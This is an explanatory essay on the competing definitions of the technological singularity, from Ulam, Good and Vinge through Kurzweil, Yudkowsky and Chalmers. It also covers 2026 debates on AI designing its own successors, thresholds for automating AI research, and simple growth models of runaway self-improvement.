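# What counts as the technological singularity: self-improving AI, an inflection point, or later consensus

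## Where the word came from and how its meanings divided

The technological singularity is a proposed turning point in history that would result from technology, usually artificial intelligence (AI). People who use the term agree on little beyond that. Some mean the point at which AI systems start building better AI systems. Others mean a period of very fast technological change, or the limit of what humans can foresee. Several leaders of AI companies said in 2026 that the singularity had already begun, while other people put it decades away or doubt that it will ever come. Some of them disagree about the facts, while others only define the word differently.

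Discussions of the singularity often use three related terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, though the exact threshold is disputed. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all such tasks. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. AGI and recursive self-improvement can each occur without the other. Human engineers might reach AGI with no help from AI, and an AI system might speed up AI research while remaining very poor at most other human work.

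### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The earliest known use of "singularity" in connection with technological progress is in an obituary. The mathematician John von Neumann died on 8 February 1957, and the American Mathematical Society asked his friend Stanislaw Ulam for a memoir. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. Humanity seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life as we know it could not continue.

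Ulam's whole report of the conversation is that single sentence, which does not mention thinking machines. He gave no date for the conversation and proposed no mechanism. The remark just before it concerns a different worry of von Neumann's, that civilisation might come to value abstract science less. "Essential singularity" is also a term from complex analysis for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value without approaching a limit. Both men knew the mathematics, but Ulam did not say whether either meant the phrase technically.

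The common claim that von Neumann coined "technological singularity" goes too far, because the words are Ulam's paraphrase. There is also some reason not to rely on their exact form, since Ulam told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that his first draft was "written in haste" and still uncorrected (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1957). A second phrase, about technological progress becoming "incomprehensibly rapid and complicated", often appears with the first but is not in Ulam's sentence. Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, calls it von Neumann's "alleged" definition.

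The British mathematician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most writers date to 1965. He began by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He reasoned that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than any human at all intellectual work could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. By his own note, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he had already given talks on the subject in October 1962 and January 1963, and he finished amending the text in May 1964. But he never used the word "singularity", as Danaylov points out. History of Information's headline *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* is fair only if "the concept" means just the runaway feedback.

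The term "technological singularity" comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge recalled first using it on a scientific panel in 1982. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a short piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity."

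The *Omni* piece centres on a problem for storytellers. Vinge wrote that once humans create intelligences greater than their own, history reaches a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". In his view, writers could no longer extrapolate honestly to an interstellar future. A story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough to keep the world intelligible.

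Ten years later Vinge expanded this into a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. Two dating errors are common. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* dates the *Omni* piece to January 1993, and Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* credits the 1993 paper with coining the term, though by Vinge's account the term was already eleven years old.

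The 1993 paper is nevertheless the text most later writers start from. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, tied the event to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and listed four routes to it:

- computers that "wake up" as superhumanly intelligent
- large networks, together with their users, that do the same
- interfaces so close that their users count as superhuman
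- biological improvement of the human brain

AI is therefore only one possible route to the singularity. Vinge argued that progress would speed up once superhuman intelligence existed, for the same reason that human progress was faster than evolution. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection works, while humans run "what if" trials in their heads thousands of times faster, and machines could run them faster still.

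Vinge's paper already contains much of the later confusion, since it describes the singularity in three different ways. Vinge distinguished his idea from those of his predecessors. He thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind, whereas "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Later in the paper, he calls the "intellectual runaway" the essence, and he explains the name by saying that the singularity is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He expected all three to arrive together, and perhaps they would. But a laboratory could in principle build one superhuman machine that never manages to improve itself, or the runaway could happen and be fairly easy to foresee.

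### Kurzweil's period of rapid change

The inventor Ray Kurzweil introduced the word to a mass audience with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, and changed its meaning. In the definition that Danaylov quotes, the singularity is "a future period during which the pace of technological change will be so rapid", and its impact so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. The word now meant a period defined by the pace of change rather than by superhuman intelligence, though Kurzweil still forecast both.

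The definition rests on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns, which Sandberg sets out step by step. An evolutionary process uses the more capable methods of one stage to create the next, so its rate of progress grows exponentially, as do returns such as speed and cost-effectiveness. As the process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, and the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. Biological evolution is one such process, and technology continues it. Any particular method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, but according to Kurzweil a new method then takes over and growth continues.

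The second level of growth is easy to write down. Suppose capability $x$ grows at a proportional rate $k$, and $k$ itself rises exponentially, $k(t) = k_0 e^{bt}$. Then

$$x(t) = x_0 \exp\left[\frac{k_0}{b}\left(e^{bt} - 1\right)\right].$$

This curve becomes extremely steep but stays finite on every date, so it has no singularity in the mathematical sense of a quantity that reaches infinity. It also has no kink. To identify the decade when change becomes "so rapid," someone has to choose a threshold, which the law doesn't specify.

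The argument's weaker assumption is that a new method always turns up in time. Alexander Chislenko made a related point in a 1998 commentary, one of eight collected in *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013). He wrote that people first plotted population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and then computer speed. Each curve, he said, drew the most attention shortly before it peaked, and each made all earlier history look like preparation for it. He had once worked out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. These examples suggest that a long run of past growth is poor evidence about which curve will keep going, but they don't show that computing will level off on any particular schedule.

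### Three schools and nine meanings

By 2007 the word's meanings had diverged enough that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, sorted them into three schools in a post for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. For each school he distinguished a modest core claim from a strong one.

Accelerating change is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so people are wrong to expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. Its strong claim is that technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when AI and other inventions will arrive.

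Vinge's event-horizon school starts from the observation that humans have been the smartest creatures on the planet for a hundred thousand years, and that human brains have produced all progress so far. Its core claim is that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. In the strong version, that future is absolutely unpredictable, because knowing what a superhuman mind would do requires a mind at least as good.

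Yudkowsky placed himself with Good in the intelligence-explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a self-reinforcing loop. The strong claim is that, as in a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement sets off on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process surges to superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

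The core claims are compatible, but the strong claims contradict one another. Yudkowsky's example is someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like. That person contradicts both the strong event-horizon claim, that nobody can predict anything after that arrival, and the strong intelligence-explosion claim, that progress stops following the old curve as soon as faster minds are doing the work. Yudkowsky did not spell out how those last two claims conflict with each other, but "intelligence will surge upward until it nears physical limits" is a prediction about the time after superhuman minds appear, which the strong event-horizon claim says nobody can make.

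The charge applies only when someone extends the curve past the arrival of superhuman intelligence. It is coherent to use a smooth curve to estimate when that intelligence will arrive and then to declare everything afterwards unknowable. Vinge did roughly this in 1993, basing his estimate largely on the trend in computer hardware.

Sandberg split the field more finely and found nine meanings in the literature.

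| Meaning | What happens | Proponents Sandberg names |
|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Kurzweil, John Smart |
| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds the development of still better technology | Flake |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky |
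| D. Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates minds smarter than human ones | Singularity Institute |
| E. Prediction horizon | Present knowledge no longer allows prediction of the future | Vinge |
| F. Phase transition | A new form of organisation appears, such as posthumans succeeding humans | Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen |
| G. Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis | Sornette, West |
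| H. Inflexion point | Growth on an S-shaped curve turns from speeding up to slowing down | Extropian FAQ, Modis |
| I. Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field reaches infinity in finite time | Few, if any |

Yudkowsky's schools reappear here as the main groupings: A, E, and C leading to D. Sandberg says that almost nobody ever claimed that anything physical would become infinite (row I), although some people dismiss the whole subject on the ground that nothing physical does. He adds that writers differ over whether the event is local or global, and over whether it takes hours or generations. The table has no separate row for the arrival of AGI as a border between two periods, though F comes closest, and nothing like the idea that the singularity happened when later historians agree that it did.

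Usage has since split by profession. Philosophers have mostly settled on C. David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) disputes the claim that AI agents able to improve themselves will soon be many times more intelligent than an ordinary person. A reader could accept his whole argument and still believe in Kurzweil's curve. Researchers in AI alignment, who work on making AI systems pursue what people intend, have largely dropped the word, according to AISafety.info, an introductory site about AI safety.

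### The event-horizon definition

On the event-horizon definition, the singularity is the point after which people cannot predict or understand events. The name comes from the boundary of a black hole, because light from inside that boundary never reaches an outside observer. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute post, Yudkowsky illustrates the reasoning with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. To know where Deep Blue will move, you would have to play chess at its level. If minds of that kind were in charge of science and the economy, the course of the world would depend on decisions that no human could work out in advance.

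The horizon depends on what Vinge called "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind, rather than "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. Speed alone would not be enough. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years would ever arrive at a human insight.

The main objection is that "unpredictable" is incomplete until someone specifies who is predicting, and what. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated both questions on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. On the question of who is predicting, Michael Lorrey wrote that to some people alive in 1998, the internet's inhabitants were already past the horizon. He argued that people's intelligence and imagination grow as they approach any given horizon, so it recedes, and the singularity "will NEVER be reached". Damien Sullivan argued instead that the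 singularity had either happened or was under way. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747, he reasoned, so firms, money, writing and law had already produced a superhuman intelligence.

Hal Finney addressed the second half, starting from the popular comparison of humans facing posthumans to insects facing humans. He observed that insects predict humans rather well in the few respects that matter to them. Butterflies avoid large animals, and lice and cockroaches thrive around humans. Humans might likewise get a few simple things right about posthumans without following their thoughts. In the chess example, too, a novice who cannot name Deep Blue's next move can still predict the winner with great confidence. Michael Nielsen, in the collection by Brin and colleagues, pointed to the laws of physics. Humans can discover today some of the limits that any future mind will face. In 1982,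 for example, physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using facts about quantum mechanics that had been available since the 1920s.

If prediction fails for different people at different times, and for some subjects but not others, there may be no single date on which it fails. Robin Hanson preferred the image of a view of the future that fades into fog.

Replying to Lorrey in the exchange that Finney and colleagues preserved, Vinge granted that someone who becomes greater than human would see a horizon and not a singularity. But he thought the change would very likely be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. A bushman and a programmer differ because of their upbringing, and either could have led the other's life, but no upbringing would enable a chimpanzee to follow an argument about quantum states. If the coming gap is of that kind, no unaugmented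 human could see past it, however well informed. Vinge also doubted that "we" would catch up with the receding horizon, since few people would call a child an embryo with a wider view, even though the child contains the embryo it grew from.

This seems a good answer to the question of who is predicting if the chimpanzee comparison holds, but Hanson gave a reason to think it does not. Goldfish fail to understand humans because they cannot think abstractly at all. In his view, a mind with general language and abstraction, such as a human's, can grasp the nature of a much more capable mind if someone explains it in enough detail. The disagreement depends on whether there is a further threshold above general abstract thought or humans have already crossed the only one, and nobody has a way to settle that yet.

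Vinge's reply also undermines unpredictability as the definition of the singularity. If the chimpanzee-sized gap is what defeats every human observer, then the singularity begins when minds beyond that gap arrive, and the failure of prediction is a consequence. Vinge came close to this view in his own 1998 summary, which called superhuman intelligence plausible and said it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier ones. That is a much weaker claim than the comparison to an impenetrable knot of space-time. Hanson, with some exasperation, took him to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans."

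### Four questions for any definition

Nick Bostrom, also writing in the collection by Brin and colleagues, imagined that superintelligence arrives and change becomes extremely fast, but the future stays fairly predictable. He asked whether people should then say that the singularity happened and Vinge was mistaken about its nature, or that it did not happen. Bostrom thought this question was purely verbal but still worth settling, so that people do not talk past one another. Answering four questions would settle most of it.

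1. What must happen? An answer should name something that could fail to occur. "Progress becomes very rapid" does not qualify until someone adds a rate, and "prediction fails" needs a predictor and a subject.

2. Is it a moment or a period? Kurzweil's singularity is explicitly a period. Vinge's in 1993 is an event, although by 1998 he allowed for a "soft takeoff" as well as a hard one, that is, a gradual passage to superintelligence as well as a sudden one. Two people can give dates decades apart and agree about everything if one of them means the start and the other the end.

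3. Can people recognise it at the time? Vinge thought in 1993 that the triggering event might surprise even the researchers involved, and in 1998 he listed a singularity that "is not recognizable" alongside one that never happens. He also remembered a man in the audience at a 1982 AI conference who reckoned that one version, a gradual merging of people and machines, had taken place centuries earlier.

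4. Does anything follow from it beyond the label? Yudkowsky pressed this against the old definition of the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest: what makes that point interesting, apart from its definition? The event-horizon definition in its strong form has an answer, and an uncomfortable one. If nobody can know anything about what comes after, then, as Bostrom noted, nobody has a reason to try to steer towards a good outcome, since no present action has consequences there that anyone could foresee.

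## The singularity as AI building better AI

On the self-improvement definition, the singularity is the point or period at which recursive self-improvement takes hold. Unlike "prediction fails", this definition refers to a particular process, which might never start. It does not specify how much of the building AI systems must do themselves, or how many generations of AI must follow one another before the process counts as having taken hold, so two people can accept the definition and still disagree about whether the singularity has begun.

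Philosophers tend to define the singularity by its result as well as by the process of self-improvement. David Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, defined it as a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence, with each generation of intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones. Under that definition, a chain of AI systems that levels off slightly above human ability isn't a singularity, though it would be if AI building better AI were enough. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad also required the growth to lead to a discontinuity in human history. Self-improvement could in principle run for years inside one company's computers without producing superintelligence or such a discontinuity.

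### Good's argument, step by step

Good's argument takes up one short paragraph of his paper. He began by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that is far better than any human at every intellectual activity. The argument is only about what would follow if someone built such a machine, and it gives no reason to think that anyone can.

His next premise, that designing machines is an intellectual activity, is true, but building a better machine takes more than design. A chip designer has to wait for a factory to make a prototype. An AI researcher has to wait for a training run to see whether an idea works, no matter how clever the researcher is.

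An ultraintelligent machine, being a better designer than any human, can design better machines than humans can, but it doesn't immediately follow that it can design one better than itself. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, closed this gap by assuming that humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine. That machine is then no better than the best machine humans can design. Since it can design something better than that, it can design something better than itself.

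The repair works for the first generation as long as the best human design isn't already the best possible one. For the second generation, it also requires the assumption that the new machine is a better designer than the machine that made it. Most of the later debate is about this assumption.

When Good predicted an intelligence explosion, he moved from what the machines *could* do to what *would* happen, ignoring the possibility that they, or the people in charge of them, decide against it. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Chalmers and many others leave out that condition when they quote the sentence, but *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* includes it.

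### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that an opponent has to say exactly which part fails. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is close to what other writers call AGI. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

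1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every premise also includes the qualification "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers kept this definition narrow because if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity, the claim that a singularity will happen absent defeaters would be true by definition.

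He gave two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close simulation would behave intelligently. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster.

Chalmers thought the most important remaining objection was that the brain is not wholly mechanical, and that thought depends partly on a nonphysical process no engineer could copy. He replied that the evidence so far favours a mechanical brain, and that even if consciousness does affect behaviour, there is little reason to think its effects are impossible to emulate, though he did not consider the question entirely settled. John Searle and Ned Block raised a different objection, that a perfect imitation of a mind might understand nothing. Chalmers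 avoided it by measuring intelligence only through behaviour. That seems right for present purposes, because a machine that designs better machines will change the world whether or not it understands what it is doing.

The second premise depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, a way of creating AI that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible in this sense, since getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because past a certain point, copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent. Machine learning looks more promising, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

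An opponent can answer that there might be no easy path from minds like ours to better ones, or that humans might be able to create intelligence up to their own level but no higher. Chalmers saw little prior reason to believe either idea. It would be odd for evolution to have just reached the upper limit of possible intelligence.

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark considered a more specific version of the worry, that the judgment separating a great researcher from a competent one may not come from more computing power and data. In that case, progress would need a new idea on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind current leading models. Favaro and Clark, whose company makes the Claude models, thought this unlikely because every capability they could measure had so far followed the same upward curve. That trend is evidence that the present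 method could be extended so far, but it is weaker evidence about research judgment, which they describe as the area where large gaps remain.

For the third premise Chalmers used mathematical induction. Call the first AI+ system $AI_1$ and its human creators $AI_0$, and let $\delta$ be the ratio of their intelligence. Suppose every system $AI_n$ creates a successor at least $\delta$ times as intelligent as itself. After $n$ generations,

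$$I_n \ge \delta^n I_0.$$

If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, it arrives after about $\log 100 / \log \delta$ generations, where $\delta$ is the factor by which intelligence grows each generation. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, that is 49 generations.

The argument therefore depends on the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. He considered it the most promising target for opponents. In his example of how it could fail, a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine is better than its maker, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow, so the series never reaches superintelligence.

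Chalmers replied that small differences in ability between people seem to make large differences to what they design. Alan Turing designed a computer, for example, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. He also argued that even if gains in intelligence do shrink, a modest increase in intelligence combined with a large increase in speed would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

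The Turing comparison has two weaknesses. Turing had decades of mathematical logic to build on, so the gap between designing a computer and designing nothing can't be credited to his extra ability alone. The comparison is also between two people who face the same problems, whereas each new generation of AI would face the problems its predecessors had failed to solve. The reply about speed is better, but it gives up part of the conclusion, since Chalmers had stipulated that speed alone doesn't count as intelligence. Yudkowsky later focused on the same issue in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he called it "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much improvement existing minds get when they work on making a better mind.

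Another objection to the whole argument is that there may be no single thing called intelligence that we can compare between a human and a machine. Chalmers showed that the argument doesn't need one. It needs only some capacity G, such as programming ability, that meets two conditions. Humans can create systems that have more G than humans do, and an increase in G brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. Then G will explode unless something prevents it, and so will any other capacity that rises with it.

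This version requires a separate assumption that improvement in one capacity goes along with improvement in others. Without it, programming ability could explode while the ability to settle political conflicts stays where it was. Chalmers thought enough capacities would correlate to make any explosion an interesting one, but he treated the extent of the correlation as an open question. He expected that if anything stopped a singularity, it would most likely be people or AI+ systems choosing not to build the next generation.

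### From AI that helps to AI that works alone

Chalmers's chain begins with a machine that creates its successor. Real laboratories hand this work to AI in stages, so someone has to decide which stage counts. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected wordings from 28 publications, starting with Good, and found that later writers never took up most of the terms. His 2007 entries, from Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro, describe a program that understands its own workings and rewrites itself. In the 2026 entries from Anthropic, an AI system designs a separate successor and need not alter itself.

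In May and June 2026, press reports and Anthropic's own essay used "recursive self-improvement" in three senses, some stricter than others. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied it to AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research, which Anthropic said it saw signs of. In Anthropic's essay, Favaro and Clark then reserved the term for an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and added that nobody had reached that point. Scientific American's coverage of the essay used the term more loosely, for AI that builds its successor "with little human input". Because the definitions differed, Anthropic was the source within a few weeks for claims both that there were signs of recursive self-improvement and that it had not happened yet.

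Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, had noticed the problem. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 460*, an issue of his newsletter, distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system can design its own successor autonomously, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories shows a compounding speed-up. His best-known forecast concerns the maximalist version. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, put the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. (Cunningham dates that issue to 2025, but it appeared in May 2026.)

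Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed more precise tests in a 2026 post on her blog Planned Obsolescence. She asks how much output a sector would lose if all its people disappeared, and how much it would lose if all its machines did. A sector reaches *adequacy* when machines can produce something without people, however slowly. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI systems would slow progress more than losing the people. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would raise productivity, as in chess, where a human partner now makes the computer play worse.

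The loss from removing machines and the loss from removing people need not add up to 100%. In Cotra's farming example, yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machinery, but they would fall by 100% without people, because tractors cannot plan a harvest. The share of the work that machines do is therefore a poor measure of how close they are to working without people. An AI system could write nearly all of a laboratory's code and still fall short of adequacy if research would stop without people to choose the next experiment.

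Cunningham also records ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", a threshold Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson introduced in 2025. Their ASARA can substitute for any remote research worker at the leading AI companies. In the same year, Davidson and Houlden used the acronym for much more powerful AI, which can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast as a human, equivalent to up to 900 researchers.

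From weakest to strongest, the thresholds are:

| Threshold | Test | Closest wording |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance | AI speeds up research that people carry out | Axios; Clark's "prosaic" version, if the speed-up compounds |
| Delegation | AI does most of the work while people set directions and judge results | The middle one of Anthropic's three scenarios |
| Adequacy | With no people, research continues at some pace above zero | Cotra; Clark's "maximalist" version, read literally |
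| Parity | Removing the AI would slow research more than removing the people | Cotra |
| Full automation | AI designs its successor alone, with little loss of speed | Eth and Davidson's ASARA |
| Supremacy | Removing the people would speed research up | Cotra |

Clark's maximalist version is less demanding than its name suggests because it doesn't specify a speed. A system that took ten years to design a better successor by itself would qualify, even in a laboratory where people and AI together need six months. No sensible company would let that system work alone, and the pace of progress would not change. Cotra's earlier definition of full automation avoids this problem by requiring that the leading company's progress would slow by less than 25% if it fired its whole technical staff. She admits that the figure is arbitrary, but without some figure, a definition could include systems too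 slow to be worth using alone.

### Hard cases

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions that a processor can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, then use the current version to compile the next. If the new version produces faster programs, compiling it with itself makes the compiler faster too. Repeating the step gains nothing, because the same source code yields the same instructions, and any further improvement needs a new idea from a programmer. This is not recursive self-improvement, because the compiler helps to produce its successor but contributes nothing to the design. The example also counts against the weakest threshold in the table, which requires only that a system help people make a better successor. Compilers meet that requirement and would be excluded only because they aren't AI.

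Delegation, in which a model writes training code while people choose the goals, is a harder case. It is already happening at Anthropic, which reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Whether delegation could lead to runaway progress depends on what happens to the human part of the work. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Favaro and Clark apply to their own company, the parts of a process that do not speed up limit the whole. If people do a fixed share $s$ of the work and AI makes the rest instantaneous, the total speed-up cannot exceed $1/s$. With 5% of the work left to people, research can go at most 20 times as fast. That would be an enormous change, but research could not keep accelerating under a fixed limit. Anthropic had already met this effect on a small scale, when human code review became a bottleneck because there was so much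 more code to review.

Favaro and Clark considered the objection that choosing the problems matters most, and answered that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight. Mostly, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and AI is good at that. So even if Claude never develops good research judgment, they expect compounding acceleration, with each person steering more and more work. This supports Clark's prosaic version but doesn't establish the maximalist one, because the steering is still the human share $s$, and the ceiling disappears only if that share keeps shrinking.

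Suppose an AI system designs one better successor with no help, and the successor cannot improve on itself. Favaro and Clark's wording counts this as recursive self-improvement even though nothing recurs, because it requires only a system that can develop its own successor. One step is plainly too few for Chalmers, whose argument requires enough steps to reach superintelligence. The bare self-improvement definition falls somewhere between the two, and no particular number of generations looks like the right minimum. The reason for stopping seems to matter instead. If the successor lacks the ability to go on, self-improvement never took hold, but if a government switched the successor off, self-improvement may well have taken hold before this defeater interrupted it.

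The loop might also have to include chip factories, though some writers think better software could be enough. Eth and Davidson's "software intelligence explosion" comes from better software alone, and Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, also in Cunningham's collection, describe one that uses a fixed stock of computing hardware. If that is possible, AI systems can close the loop inside existing data centres. If each generation needs new chips, people remain part of the loop for as long as they build and run the factories. Cotra therefore has a second set of milestones for AI *production*, which covers chips, the factories and equipment that make them, and power plants. She expects AI to pass these after the research milestones because they involve physical work such as mining and maintenance. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee doubted that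 AI would ever sustain itself without people, while Cotra thought this was nearly imminent.

A fully automated chip factory would not necessarily mean that AI was building better AI. If the factory only made hardware to run more copies of the same model, AI would be reproducing itself without improving. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek distinguish, in economic terms, between automated production, which lets machines self-replicate, and automated research, which lets them self-improve. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) likewise treats an industrial explosion separately from an intelligence explosion. A process that runs through factories is still recursive self-improvement if the machines it produces are better designers, though it would probably be slower than one that relies only on software.

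Suppose human researchers, without any help from AI, find a new method and build a superintelligence at the first attempt. Under the self-improvement definition, this is not a singularity, and none will occur if the machine never designs another machine. Under Vinge's 1993 definition, it is a singularity immediately. Someone who finds it absurd to say that no singularity has occurred probably cares more about superintelligence than about the process that leads to it. Enhanced human brains raise a similar difficulty. Chalmers counted people with brain implants as artificial for the purposes of his argument, so a series of implanted scientists designing better implants could count as an intelligence explosion, although few people would describe it as AI building AI.

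The strongest counterexample to the definition is self-improvement that has little effect outside the laboratory. Favaro and Clark wrote that recursive improvement alone does not suggest an immediate change in industrial production, how societies organise or how markets function. More intelligence cannot shorten the decades needed to observe a drug's long-term effects. They did expect the skills to carry over to other sciences. If they are wrong about that, AI systems could become superb at designing AI systems and little else, and the definition would count this as a turning point in history even though little else had changed. Thorstad's third component, the discontinuity, excludes this case, but nobody can apply a definition that includes it until the consequences are visible.

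### Tools have always made better tools

People have used hammers to make better hammers and lathes to make better lathes, and engineers have used computers to design computer chips for decades. If "AI building better AI" is only the latest example, the definition describes nothing new, and the singularity either began in the Stone Age or is not an event. The title *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* also suggests that the process has already begun.

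In an interview that PJ Media (2026) quotes, Clark answers that until now people have had to come up with the ideas for improving a technology. A technology that generates those ideas itself would be new. This is a good reply to the hammer example, but it treats three different additions to ordinary toolmaking as one.

The first candidate is compounding, where each improvement makes the next one easier. Compounding alone isn't enough, because tools have always worked this way and economies compounded long before computers existed. This is a problem for Clark's prosaic version, since a compounding speed-up in a laboratory's productivity differs from earlier compounding only in speed. Anyone who calls it the singularity has to say how fast is fast enough, which makes the claim about the shape of a curve.

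A closed loop, in which machines can carry out every step from one generation to the next, including having the ideas, is more distinctive. Cotra observes that in every major sector of the economy, removing the people has always reduced output to zero. A closed loop in AI research would therefore break with the history of toolmaking. But a closed loop can be extremely slow, or can fade out. Chalmers mentions evolution as a possible indirect example of a self-improving process, since it produces more intelligent creatures from less intelligent ones without human help. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first animals to humans.

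Removing the human bottleneck means that people no longer set the pace. This is a stronger condition than closing the loop, which requires only that the machines can manage without people. In Favaro and Clark's third scenario, full self-improvement, the pace depends entirely on computing power and on how quickly the systems find more efficient algorithms. This would be new, but it could still produce only a single jump. If gains halved with each generation, the AI systems would quickly work through the remaining improvements and then have almost nothing left to find.

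None of the three conditions is sufficient alone, but two of them together answer the objection. The human bottleneck must be gone, which implies a closed loop, and the gains must compound, so that each generation is better than the last and also better at producing the next. Hammers and lathes fail the first condition, and a system that improves itself once and stops fails the second. On this reading, a laboratory in which AI does most of the work under human direction has not reached the singularity, however productive it becomes.

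The stricter version is hard to apply at the time. Compounding shows up only over several generations, and in its early steps a process that is about to fade looks much like one that will run away. Testing whether humans are still a bottleneck would mean taking them out of the research, and nobody has much reason to do that early. Cotra thought in 2026 that progress would stop within weeks if AI agents had to take over all AI research, but she also wrote that she would not be totally shocked to learn that they had already reached adequacy. A company with barely adequate agents would keep its human researchers because research would go much faster with them, so it would not learn that the agents could continue without them.

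## When self-improvement runs away: the mathematics

Each generation of AI can be better than the last at building its successor, and progress can still slow down. In the simplest growth models, a single number decides whether this happens. Let $A$ be the capability of AI systems, and suppose it grows according to

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{\varphi}.$$

The exponent $\varphi$ measures how strongly existing capability speeds further progress. If $\varphi$ is 0, $A$ rises by the same amount every year, regardless of its current level. Any value above 0 gives a feedback loop, because more capable systems add more capability per year. The growth rate, meaning the yearly gain as a proportion of $A$, equals $A^{\varphi-1}$. As $A$ rises, this rate falls if $\varphi$ is below 1, stays constant if $\varphi$ is 1, and rises if $\varphi$ is above 1.

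If $A$ starts at 1 and time is in years, the equation has these solutions:

| $\varphi$ | Solution | After 1 year | After 1.9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $(1 + t/2)^2$ | 2.25 | 3.8 | 36 |
| 1 | $e^t$ | 2.7 | 6.7 | about 22,000 |
| 1.5 | $(1 - t/2)^{-2}$ | 4 | 400 | none: infinite at 2 years |

When $\varphi$ is 0.5, AI systems keep adding capability faster as they become more capable. After ten years they add it six times as fast as they did at the start. But they also have 36 times as much capability, so their growth rate has dropped from 100% a year to about 17%.

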